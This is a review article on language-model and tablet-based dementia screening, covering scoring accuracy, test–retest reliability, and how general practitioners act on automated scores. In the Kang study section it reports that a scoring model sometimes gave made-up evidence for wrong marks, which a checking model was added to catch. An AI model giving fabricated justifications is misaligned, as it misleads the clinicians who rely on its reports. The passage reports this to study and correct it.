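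There is little evidence on DiAbot's ratings. Alshamlan wrote 80 scripted patient conversations and was the only person to judge DiAbot's ratings of them, agreeing with 76. Most disagreements were about home and hobbies, where the line between a questionable and a mild rating depends on how active the person used to be. DiAbot has not been tested with real patients. It also does not interview an informant, which is a serious gap because patients tend to under-report their difficulties as their impairment gets worse.

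### Letting ordinary software do the counting

In *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for dividing the work this way. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to mark spoken MoCA items and a 16-word memory test from manual transcripts of Cantonese speakers. The model interpreted the answers, for example by deciding which words were animals and removing repeats, and ordinary code did the counting. A second model then checked each result against the transcript and sent back any errors. The table shows how often the marks for 68 people exactly matched the human marks, with and without these safeguards.

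| Task | Full system | No checking model | No separate counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits | 98.5% | 98.5% | 77.3% |
| Subtracting sevens | 82.4% | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| Abstraction | 82.3% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| All six MoCA tasks | 90.5% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Word recall after 10 minutes | 94.1% | 94.1% | 27.9% |

When the model counted the recalled words itself, its count was off by more than two on average. Kang and colleagues added the checking model because the first model sometimes gave made-up evidence for a wrong mark. A doctor who read only the explanation, and not the transcript, could not detect this. The checking model helped most with abstraction, in which the patient says what two things have in common and the marker decides whether the answer is good enough.

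### Rating how someone describes a picture

A picture description has no list of correct answers, so rating one takes more judgement than marking a MoCA item. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate 459 Pitt corpus descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. They took seven constructs (abilities that a score is supposed to capture) from an earlier analysis of the same task.

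The prompt described the picture, explained how the transcripts mark pauses, and defined each construct. The model had to score each construct from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) and support the score with quotations. The prompt also included five worked examples whose scores a senior speech-language pathologist had reviewed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models tested. The table compares its scores from manual and automatic transcripts. The correlations are negative because a higher severity score corresponds to a lower MMSE score.

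| Construct | What the model rates | MMSE correlation, manual | MMSE correlation, automatic | Test–retest ICC, manual | Test–retest ICC, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Describing the most relevant things | −0.65 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Semantic categories | Specific words, such as "boy" for "child" | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Referential cohesion | Clear use of "he" and "she" | −0.62 | −0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
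| Causal and temporal relations | Events in a logical order | −0.50 | −0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Mental state language | What the characters think or feel | −0.39 | −0.37 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Structural language | Accurate and complex speech | −0.62 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| General cognition | Organised, without repetition | −0.61 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

With manual transcripts, only about half of the variation in these scores reflected lasting differences between people. The rest could come from the speaker describing the picture differently on another visit, or from the model scoring inconsistently. The ICC can't separate these two sources because it compares descriptions from two visits. Rating the same description several times would show how much comes from the model.

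Automatic transcripts weakened every correlation with the MMSE. They also raised healthy people's average severity score on all seven constructs, for example from 0.60 to 0.87 on saliency, so a cut-off chosen with manual transcripts would flag more healthy people if used with automatic ones. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using the seven scores. Its accuracy was similar with manual transcripts (85%) and automatic ones (84%), though the test group had only 48 people.

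Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the transcript.

| Model | Saliency, healthy people | Saliency, impaired people | Test–retest ICC | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.87 | 2.08 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.78 | 2.11 | 0.12 | 63% |

All four models rated the same transcripts using the same definitions, but Claude's average rating for healthy speakers was between normal and mild, while GPT-4o mini's was close to moderate. Privacy rules may limit which model a clinic can use. Xu and colleagues could not send their second set of recordings to an outside company, so for that set they used only Llama, which runs on a local computer. Llama barely separated the impaired people from the healthy ones, although the impaired people also had milder symptoms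 than those in the first set.

Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed Claude's ratings of ten descriptions and rated their agreement at 3.99 out of 5 on average. They had already seen the diagnosis, the MMSE score and Claude's explanation, so this is evidence that the ratings looked reasonable, but weaker evidence that the pathologists would have given the same ones. They objected that Claude treated informal speech such as "outta" and "hafta" as a sign of impairment. They also objected that it penalised people for not mentioning what the characters were thinking, although the instructions don't require this. Healthy speakers scored an average of 1.48 on that measure, about halfway between mild and moderate impairment. These errors are consistent, so using the same prompt for everyone would repeat them.

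### Asking a model for the diagnosis

The first studies asked chatbots directly whether the speaker had Alzheimer's disease, without assessing the constructs. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, review an early test of three chatbots, all now obsolete, on 71 recordings. Averaged over two prompts, ChatGPT-3.5 was right 52% of the time, ChatGPT-4 38% and Google's Bard 54%. ChatGPT-4 answered "unsure" for more than half of the patients with Alzheimer's, and Bard labelled about 60% of the healthy people as having the disease.

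Later models have done better, but by less than their progress on other tasks might suggest. *ADReasoner* (2026) reports that, with no task-specific training, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 63% accurate and GPT-audio-1.5 was 66% accurate on recordings from the Pitt corpus, compared with 81% for a model trained for the task. On recordings from *PROCESS-2* and its predecessor, the two general models were 73% and 76% accurate, but their F1 scores were only 0.53 and 0.50, so they must have missed many impaired people, raised many false alarms, or both.

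Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MindBridge*, tried several set-ups on 109 recordings from DementiaBank, the archive that holds the Pitt corpus. The best set-up was right 70.3% of the time when it gave a valid answer. Assigning every recording to the larger group would have been right 56% of the time, and some set-ups did this.

### The same interview, a different rating

*Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a rating depends on the set-up. The Nuremberg group gave three open language models the transcripts of 154 history-taking interviews between patients and psychologists. The models rated each patient's dementia from 0 to 4, matching the first five stages of an established scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts.

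The average error ranged from 1.11 to 1.68 stages, depending on the model, the transcript, and the wording and order of the requests. DeepHermes, for example, had an error of 1.25 when asked to rate the patient's language in one message and the stage of dementia in the next, and 1.44 when asked for both in a single message. Telling Qwen3 to reason at length first usually made it less accurate. Ratings were usually more accurate with automatic transcripts than with manual ones, unlike in Xu's study, probably because these automatic transcripts gave the length of each pause in seconds.

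Even the smallest of these errors is more than one stage. The error fell to 0.78 when the models rated separate features, such as word-finding difficulty, and a second program, trained on the experts' ratings, combined the results. As in Xu's study, the language model was more useful for describing the speech than for making the final judgement.

If the developers fix these choices in advance, every patient gets the same version of the test, so the choices don't make it unfair. But Braun and colleagues tried 90 combinations for dementia alone, and the combination that does best on one group of patients will probably do less well on the next.

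Developers can also limit the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Xu and colleagues set it low, at 0.2, which reduces variation without removing it. Another option is to run the model several times and take the majority answer.

Neither precaution helps when the model changes. A company can update or withdraw the version that researchers validated, and after a change as large as the one from Claude to GPT-4o mini, the old cut-off would mean something different. A clinic can keep its own copy of an open model, as Braun's and Kang's groups did, and use it unchanged, but that model may be weaker.

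### Follow-up questions that differ between patients

A language model that conducts the interview adds another kind of variation because it changes the questions. Breithaupt and colleagues gave their interviewing agent its whole script at once for half of the participants and one topic at a time for the rest.

| | Whole script | One topic at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 39 minutes | 62 minutes |
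| Sensitivity | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| Median share of unclear answers | 16.7% | 10.0% |

When given the whole script, the agent often asked several questions in one turn. It once asked about changes in empathy and then about openness to scams before the patient could answer the first question. When given one topic at a time, it asked more clarifying questions, which probably explains the clearer answers. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The one-topic version also sometimes skipped topics or got stuck on one, and one interview went on so long that the participant gave up.

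Two patients who speak to the same version can therefore have different interviews. This is partly intended, because the agent, unlike CognoSpeak's virtual interviewer, can rephrase a question that someone has misunderstood. But its follow-up questions can also mislead. When Gu and colleagues had ten adults type answers about their day, some of the follow-up questions assumed events or feelings that the person had never mentioned. The participants could correct these mistakes, but someone with a poor memory might go along with them, and a rater would then treat the answer as the patient's own account.

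It would be a serious fault for a language model to improvise in a scored test such as the MoCA, because an improvised hint would make one patient's score incomparable with another's. Improvising matters less in history-taking, where specialists also choose their own questions, as long as the doctor can see the exact question behind each answer.

People and language models both have difficulty checking afterwards whether an interviewer kept to the rules. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled the purpose of 8,250 remarks from in-person cognitive assessments, for example as a question, an explanation or a check of understanding. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.46). The most accurate language model chose the agreed label, out of 56 possible labels, only 48% of the time.

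### Comparing the models with human raters

Human raters are also inconsistent, so a model can improve on them without being perfect. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compares the two directly, though for psychiatric illness rather than dementia. 108 early-career clinicians watched three simulated interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms, while ten language models worked from transcripts. An expert panel supplied the correct answers. The two best models had an accuracy of 0.72, higher than about 64% of the clinicians.

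The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that the panel did not find, while the models more often answered that a symptom could not be assessed. In a dementia screen, inferring symptoms this way would tend to produce false alarms. Marking more symptoms as impossible to assess would be safer if a person followed them up, but would lead to missed cases if the software counted them as normal.

Language models' scoring of story recall is harder to judge. Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o's scores for 28 people correlated at about 0.65 with human raters' scores. This seemingly poor agreement doesn't show whose scores were wrong, because Connor and colleagues found that human raters often depart from the manual on story recall.

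With a fixed model and prompt, every clinic can use the same definitions, cover the same topics and wait equally long for slow answers. Whether this improves screening is still unknown. Omidi and colleagues report that nobody has yet evaluated a screening method based on a language model in a preregistered, prospective study of the people it would be used to screen.

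## Computerised tests in general practice and their effect on doctors' decisions

Simpler computerised tests have already reached general practice, where researchers can compare them with doctors and see how doctors use the results. The closest comparison with doctors' own judgement comes from a study of BioCog, a tablet test from Lund University in Sweden that patients take by themselves. In *Primary care detection of Alzheimer's disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test*, Tideman, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried it on 403 patients at 19 primary care centres.

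### How BioCog reaches a result

The test takes about 11 minutes. The patient learns ten words over three rounds, does a task that measures mental speed, and gives the weekday, date, month and year. After a delay, the patient recalls the words and, according to The Medical Republic's *From paper to pixels*, picks them out from a list of 30. The tablet also records timings, such as how long the patient spends searching among the words (Alzheimer Europe, *Researchers develop a new digital cognitive test for diagnosing AD*, 2025).

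A logistic regression turns the measurements into a probability:

probability of impairment = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher values bring it closer to 1. Tideman and colleagues chose the weights using 223 memory-clinic patients. They kept six of the nine measurements they started with, listed here from most to least important: words recalled after the delay, correct answers on the speed task, words recalled in the three learning rounds, age, words recognised, and total time taken over the learning rounds, which is the only pure timing measure. An examiner with a stopwatch could collect much the same information, but would need a calculator to weigh the six measurements by the same formula for every patient.

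The researchers first used a single probability cut-off of 0.575, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity among the memory-clinic patients. They also tried two cut-offs, classing patients below 0.332 as unimpaired and those above 0.769 as impaired, with fuller testing for anyone in between. A patient with a probability of 0.60 would test positive with the single cut-off but need fuller testing with the two cut-offs.

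With two cut-offs, BioCog was right about 90% of the primary care patients it classified, but it left 18% undecided. Judging from the published figures, the single cut-off was right for only about 60% of that undecided group. It is sensible to have a person assess those patients, but the 90% excludes them, so it isn't comparable with figures for doctors, who had to classify every patient.

### BioCog compared with the doctors

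The doctors had the MMSE, the MoCA, a CT scan of the brain and their own assessment of the patient when they reported whether the patient had MCI, dementia, or only a subjective complaint. Across the 365 patients with a doctor's judgement, the doctors were right 73% of the time and BioCog, with its single cut-off, was right 85% of the time, a difference of about 44 patients.

The reference standard for impairment was the RBANS, a set of 12 short tests that neuropsychologists gave at a memory clinic in about half an hour. Patients counted as impaired if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for their age. This standard still depended on examiners to give and mark the tests.

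This standard also favours BioCog over doctors. BioCog and the RBANS both measure test performance, whereas a diagnosis of MCI or dementia also depends on the patient's history and daily life. Suppose a retired engineer can no longer manage the household accounts but still scores just inside the normal range. A doctor who diagnoses MCI may well be right, but the study would count the diagnosis as an error.

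Tideman and colleagues checked this by replacing the RBANS with the Clinical Dementia Rating, the interview-based scale that DiAbot follows. A dementia specialist who did not know the BioCog result made the ratings. BioCog's accuracy fell from 85% to 82%, but it still did better than the doctors, so its similarity to the RBANS can't fully explain its advantage.

The comparison leaves out the doctors' earlier judgement about whom to test. They invited only patients whose symptoms might reasonably come from a neurodegenerative disease, and treated or referred those with an obvious other cause, such as depression or a sleep disorder. The comparison therefore doesn't count the patients they correctly ruled out, and nobody knows how BioCog would have classified them. The selection also left a group in which 57% were impaired, which helps explain BioCog's PPV of 87%. If only 20% of the patients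 tested were impaired, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 55%.

The researchers also compared BioCog with other tests in the 381 patients who had taken all of them. One was the paired-associations learning task from CANTAB, an older computerised test.

| Test | Positive result | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCog | Above 0.575 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
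| CANTAB | More than 41 errors | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Mini-Cog | Below 4 | 75% | 77% | 72% |
| MMSE | Below 27 | 71% | 64% | 80% |
| MoCA | Below 26 | 67% | 98% | 27% |

The MoCA came last because its usual cut-off flagged nearly three-quarters of the unimpaired patients as impaired, a problem with the cut-off more than with the marking. BioCog's cut-off was based on Swedish patients and a similar definition of impairment, while the other tests used cut-offs from the literature. But BioCog still performed better when the researchers used the full range of scores and adjusted for demographics, so the cut-offs don't explain all of its advantage.

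The doctors' 73% is barely higher than the MMSE's 71%, although they had the MMSE result and much other evidence. They may have weighed the extra evidence badly, or it may have covered things that the RBANS doesn't measure. The paper gives one pooled figure for all the doctors, so it doesn't show how much they differed or whether the best of them matched the software.

Tideman and colleagues write that BioCog "eliminates variability introduced by differences in scoring or interpretation". The claim is fair for scoring, but interpretation would become uniform only if doctors all responded to a given result in the same way, and the study did not examine how doctors would use BioCog. The researchers want it to complement clinical judgement, not replace it.

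### What the blood test can settle

The researchers then simulated a second step, in which patients with a positive BioCog result have a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The blood test, from C2N Diagnostics, combines measurements of amyloid and p-tau217 into a score from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 36. Some of the paper's authors work for C2N. The table shows how well each approach identified people whose impairment was due to Alzheimer's.

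| Approach | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCog, then blood test | 90% | 84% | 92% | 83% |
| Blood test alone | 80% | 92% | 75% | 63% |
| Doctors, no biomarkers | 70% | 56% | 76% | 52% |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows comes from the blood test, because the doctors had to guess at a brain disease they could not measure. A comparison with doctors who had also seen the blood result would be a better test of their judgement.

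Like the amyloid scans in Bio-Hermes, the blood test doesn't depend on an examiner's marking, but it detects Alzheimer's pathology rather than impairment. By the paper's estimate, about 20–25% of people with subjective cognitive decline have Alzheimer's pathology, even though they perform normally on cognitive tests. The blood test alone therefore gave false positives in 17% of all patients.

A blood test also cannot show what is causing an impairment, because a patient may have amyloid in the brain and also have had several small strokes. In the Swedish study, dementia specialists and neuropsychologists decided the main cause by discussion, with access to spinal fluid or brain scan results, and the analysis counted mixed cases as Alzheimer's. BioCog flagged 82 of the 96 impaired patients who did not have Alzheimer's disease. A negative blood result would make Alzheimer's less likely in these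 patients, but doctors would still need to find the cause of their impairment.

### More diagnoses with TabCAT-BHA

BioCog's researchers compared the test with doctors but did not study doctors using it. An American study of another tablet test, the TabCAT Brain Health Assessment (TabCAT-BHA), examined doctors' use of the test rather than comparing it with them. The doctor requests the ten-minute test when a patient has a memory problem and receives the result automatically, according to *Stakeholder-informed pragmatic trial protocol of the TabCAT-BHA*.

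In *Enhancing early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care with the TabCAT-BHA*, Breithaupt, Sideman and colleagues (2025) report introducing the test at a family medicine clinic where 21 doctors and other providers looked after 2,733 eligible patients. Medical assistants gave the test, and 95% of the providers used it. The providers became more likely to diagnose a cognitive disorder, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.72 (confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If they had previously diagnosed 50 patients in every 1,000, they would have diagnosed about 83 afterwards, with a confidence interval of about 56 to 121.

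The clinic's diagnosis rate stayed higher after the research support ended. The providers also felt more confident and less stressed about diagnosing dementia, and preferred the tablet to traditional tests. Since doctors miss so many cases, some of the extra diagnoses were probably overdue. However, the study measured diagnoses, referrals and use of the test, but not whether the diagnoses were correct. The providers' confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

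The increase is also hard to credit to automatic scoring. *Health system outcomes following an integrated intervention to improve detection* (Gaster, Suchsland and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme of webinars, checklists in the electronic record and tools for the examination room, used by 94 primary care providers. Over two years, new diagnoses of MCI or dementia rose from 17.0 a quarter to 37.8. At the initial rate, the average provider made one such diagnosis about every 16 months. When doctors start from such a low rate, any programme that prompts them to look for impairment may raise it.

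A randomised trial of TabCAT-BHA in 26 clinics should give better evidence on whether the approach changes care. It won't isolate the effect of the scoring either, because the clinics also get training, decision support and a nurse. According to *Early Learnings from a Stakeholder‐Informed Pragmatic Trial of the TabCAT‐Brain Health Assessment*, if the tablet score suggests impairment, the nurse asks a relative or carer about the patient's daily functioning and behaviour and reads the medical record. The nurse then weighs this information with the score to reach a preliminary classification, so interpreting the score still takes human judgement.

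### The Digital Clock and Recall in seven Indiana clinics

Fowler, Hammers and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Implementing a Digital Cognitive Assessment*, tried the Digital Clock and Recall, which is scored from 0 to 5, as a routine screen for patients aged 65 and over at seven clinics. Linus Health supplied the test for free. In one year, the clinics completed 1,808 tests across 16,708 visits by eligible patients, a rate of 10.8%.

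Most of the tests that were not done were never offered to the patient. Clinicians declined the test on the patient's behalf at 19.5% of visits, and another 35.7% of visits fell outside each clinic's own rules, such as testing only at annual check-ups. The paper reports that patients refused "only 22% of the time", but that is a share of all eligible visits. Patients refused at about two-thirds of the visits where they either refused, started or completed the test.

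Uptake also depended heavily on the clinic. At one clinic 39% of the patients on record took the test, and at another fewer than 1% did. Large differences remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and race. *Implementing Digital Cognitive Assessments to Detect Cognitive Impairment*, which covers the international programme that included the Indiana project, also reports that the number of people screened varied widely between the programme's seven health systems. Identical marking can't make screening uniform if the decision to test varies this much.

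Of the 1,722 patients tested, 44.3% had an unimpaired result, 36.5% a borderline one and 13.7% an impaired one. The software could not score the other 5.6%. The researchers gave doctors suggested steps for each result but left the decisions to them. Many doctors asked for help, so in the third month the researchers added a nurse, called a brain health navigator, to assist with follow-up.

| Within 90 days | Impaired result (236) | Borderline result (628) |
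|---|---|---|
| Referred to the nurse navigator | 62.7% | 47.6% |
| Vitamin B12 test ordered | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| Head or neck imaging ordered | 16.9% | 7.6% |
| Referred to neurology | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| New diagnosis of MCI | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| New diagnosis of dementia | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Of the 864 patients with an impaired or borderline result, 30 received a new diagnosis. Some of the others were no doubt false alarms, and some were probably still waiting to see a specialist, since 90 days is a short time. In other cases the doctor may have disregarded the result. The researchers had no independent diagnoses, so they can't say how many patients fall into each group. Like the TabCAT-BHA study, this one did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or whether doctors' decisions became more alike.

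### What GPs expect from a score

For *Using artificial intelligence (CognoSpeak™) in memory assessments* (2026), Illingworth, Mutlow and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs in South Yorkshire about CognoSpeak, the test with a virtual interviewer. All the GPs watched a six-minute demonstration but none had used the test, so the interviews show what they expected rather than how they would behave.

Several GPs wanted a standard score to track patients with MCI from year to year, and one called the test "a really good, objective tool" for showing a family how fast someone was declining. That use depends on test–retest reliability, which nobody has reported for CognoSpeak. Another GP felt confident about clear cases and wanted help with borderline ones. A test is most likely to be wrong in those cases, as BioCog's undecided group shows.

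The developers proposed referring anyone with a probability of dementia above 50%. GPs found this unacceptable, and one said it was "like flipping a coin". That comparison is a little unfair because, if the probabilities are accurate, only patients right at the threshold have even odds of dementia, and most of those referred will have a higher probability.

The objection still has force, because a threshold expresses a view about which mistakes matter more. Suppose a missed case does M units of harm and an unnecessary referral does F. Referring a patient with probability p does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the best threshold is:

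threshold = F / (F + M)

A referral threshold of 50% treats a missed case and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. A GP who thinks a missed case is four times as bad should refer at 20%, and one who worries most about a two-year waiting list might prefer 70%. A fixed threshold makes these GPs act alike by replacing their own judgements of how bad each mistake is. The probabilities also need to be accurate, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of impaired and healthy people will tend to overestimate the probability of impairment in a practice where it is less common.

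The GPs did not think their own judgement was the weak part of the system. One said that history and conversation with the patient "really make my decision", and another complained of a "tick-box" referral process. They also described patients whose low scores are hard to interpret because of depression, heavy drinking or learning difficulties. One asked what a GP should do with a worried patient whose score falls below the threshold. Some thought the test belonged in memory clinics, and others saw no use for it.

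### Surveys, standards and regulation

Few doctors use computerised cognitive tests yet, so few have had to decide how far to trust the scores. Patient Care reports that in surveys of members of the American Academy of Family Physicians and the Gerontological Society of America in August and September 2025, only 3% of the family doctors and 13% of the society's respondents used the tests. More than 95% of each group were at least somewhat interested in them. Their main concerns were poor links with electronic records, too little clinical guidance, and patients' difficulty with the technology.

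The Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, a group of business leaders, commissioned the surveys. It also convened the working group that produced Thompson and colleagues' standards for clinic tests. The standards distinguish three uses for a digital test: detecting impairment, supporting a diagnosis of MCI or dementia, and describing a patient's pattern of strengths and weaknesses to help identify the cause. Evidence for one use doesn't necessarily support another.

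The group's near-term priority is that digital tests should perform at least as well as non-digital ones. A standard like this is necessary because *Diagnostic Accuracy of Touchscreen-Based Tests for Mild Cognitive Disorders* found sensitivities from 0.41 to 1.00 and specificities from 0.56 to 1.00 across 34 studies. But how hard the standard is to meet depends on the comparison paper test and its cut-off. For example, every test in the Swedish comparison was more accurate than the MoCA with a cut-off of 26.

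American regulators are stricter about diagnosis. The federal rule, eCFR's *Computerized cognitive assessment aid*, defines such an aid as a prescription device that uses scores on cognitive tasks to interpret a person's current level of function. It states that the aid "does not identify the presence or absence of clinical diagnoses" and is not intended as a diagnostic device, either alone or alongside other evidence. The label must carry a warning about this and summarise any testing, including, if available, the test's accuracy, its repeatability and how the developers set the cut-offs.

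The US Food and Drug Administration's description of the category in *Product Classification* refers to "objective measurements of cognitive function as a screening aid" for people aged 55 and over. Clinicians can use these measurements to look for possible decline, refer patients for further testing and monitor changes. Here "objective" describes the measurement, and the clinician still decides what is wrong.

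### Trusting a score too much, or only when it fits

BioCog's proposed workflow could lead doctors to give a test score too much weight over other evidence, because a patient with a negative result would count as unimpaired without further testing, as Alzforum describes. At a sensitivity of 88%, about one impaired patient in eight would be falsely reassured, perhaps despite a daughter's account of months of missed appointments. Accepting every positive result would also be risky, because many would be wrong in a practice where few patients are impaired.

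Doctors act on these scores. In *Digital Assessment of Cognitive Health in Outpatient Primary Care*, a Massachusetts study of the Linus Health test, six of the seven doctors said the results had influenced their care. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Supports Use of Digital Cognitive Screening in Primary Care Workflow* reports that 47 of the 150 patients had a borderline or positive result, and that the doctors responded with 84 laboratory orders or referrals within 20 days. These orders and referrals could reflect good care or too much trust in the test, depending on how many of the 47 patients were impaired.

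The Linus Health software can also recommend what to do next. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, company researchers Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues (2026) asked five neurologists to assess those recommendations. This is a reasonable check on their content, but it uses specialists' opinions as the standard, so a GP who automatically follows the advice is relying on someone else's judgement.

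Researchers can favour a machine's result too. Where TabCAT-BHA, a tablet test, classified people in Peru differently from the Clinical Dementia Rating, *Peruvian validation and standardization of the TabCAT-brain health assessment* linked the disagreement to the rating's limitations. That may be right, but the tablet test could also have been wrong.

The other risk is that doctors accept the scores that match their first impression and explain away the rest. Suppose two patients each have a BioCog probability of 0.80. One is a retired headteacher who talks easily, and the doctor blames the score on a bad night's sleep and makes no referral. The other is a hesitant man who lives alone, and the doctor refers him. The doctor's impressions have led to different decisions for the same score. If the doctor would have referred only the second patient without the test, the test has not affected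 either decision.

There is less direct evidence of this habit. In Indiana, more than a third of the patients with an impaired result were not referred to the nurse navigator, though the doctors may have had good reasons. Some South Yorkshire GPs already work around referral rules they think would keep a patient from a specialist, and one called it "a bit of game-playing". Doctors who do this for a patient's benefit might also work around an inconvenient score.

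Doctors are also sometimes right to set a score aside, which makes it hard to tell when they are doing so out of habit. The Indiana test classed 26% of Black patients as impaired, compared with 10% of White patients, and patients with impaired results had fewer years of education on average. A doctor who knows that tests often flag healthy people with less schooling might reasonably discount some of these results. But routinely discounting them would leave real impairment undetected in Black patients, whom American doctors already tend to diagnose late.

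Researchers could measure both risks by asking doctors for an opinion before and after they see the score, then comparing each opinion with a later specialist diagnosis. Doctors who rely on the score too much would change correct opinions to match wrong scores, while those who dismiss it would keep wrong opinions despite correct scores. If several doctors assessed the same patients, researchers could also check whether the doctors agreed more after seeing the score.
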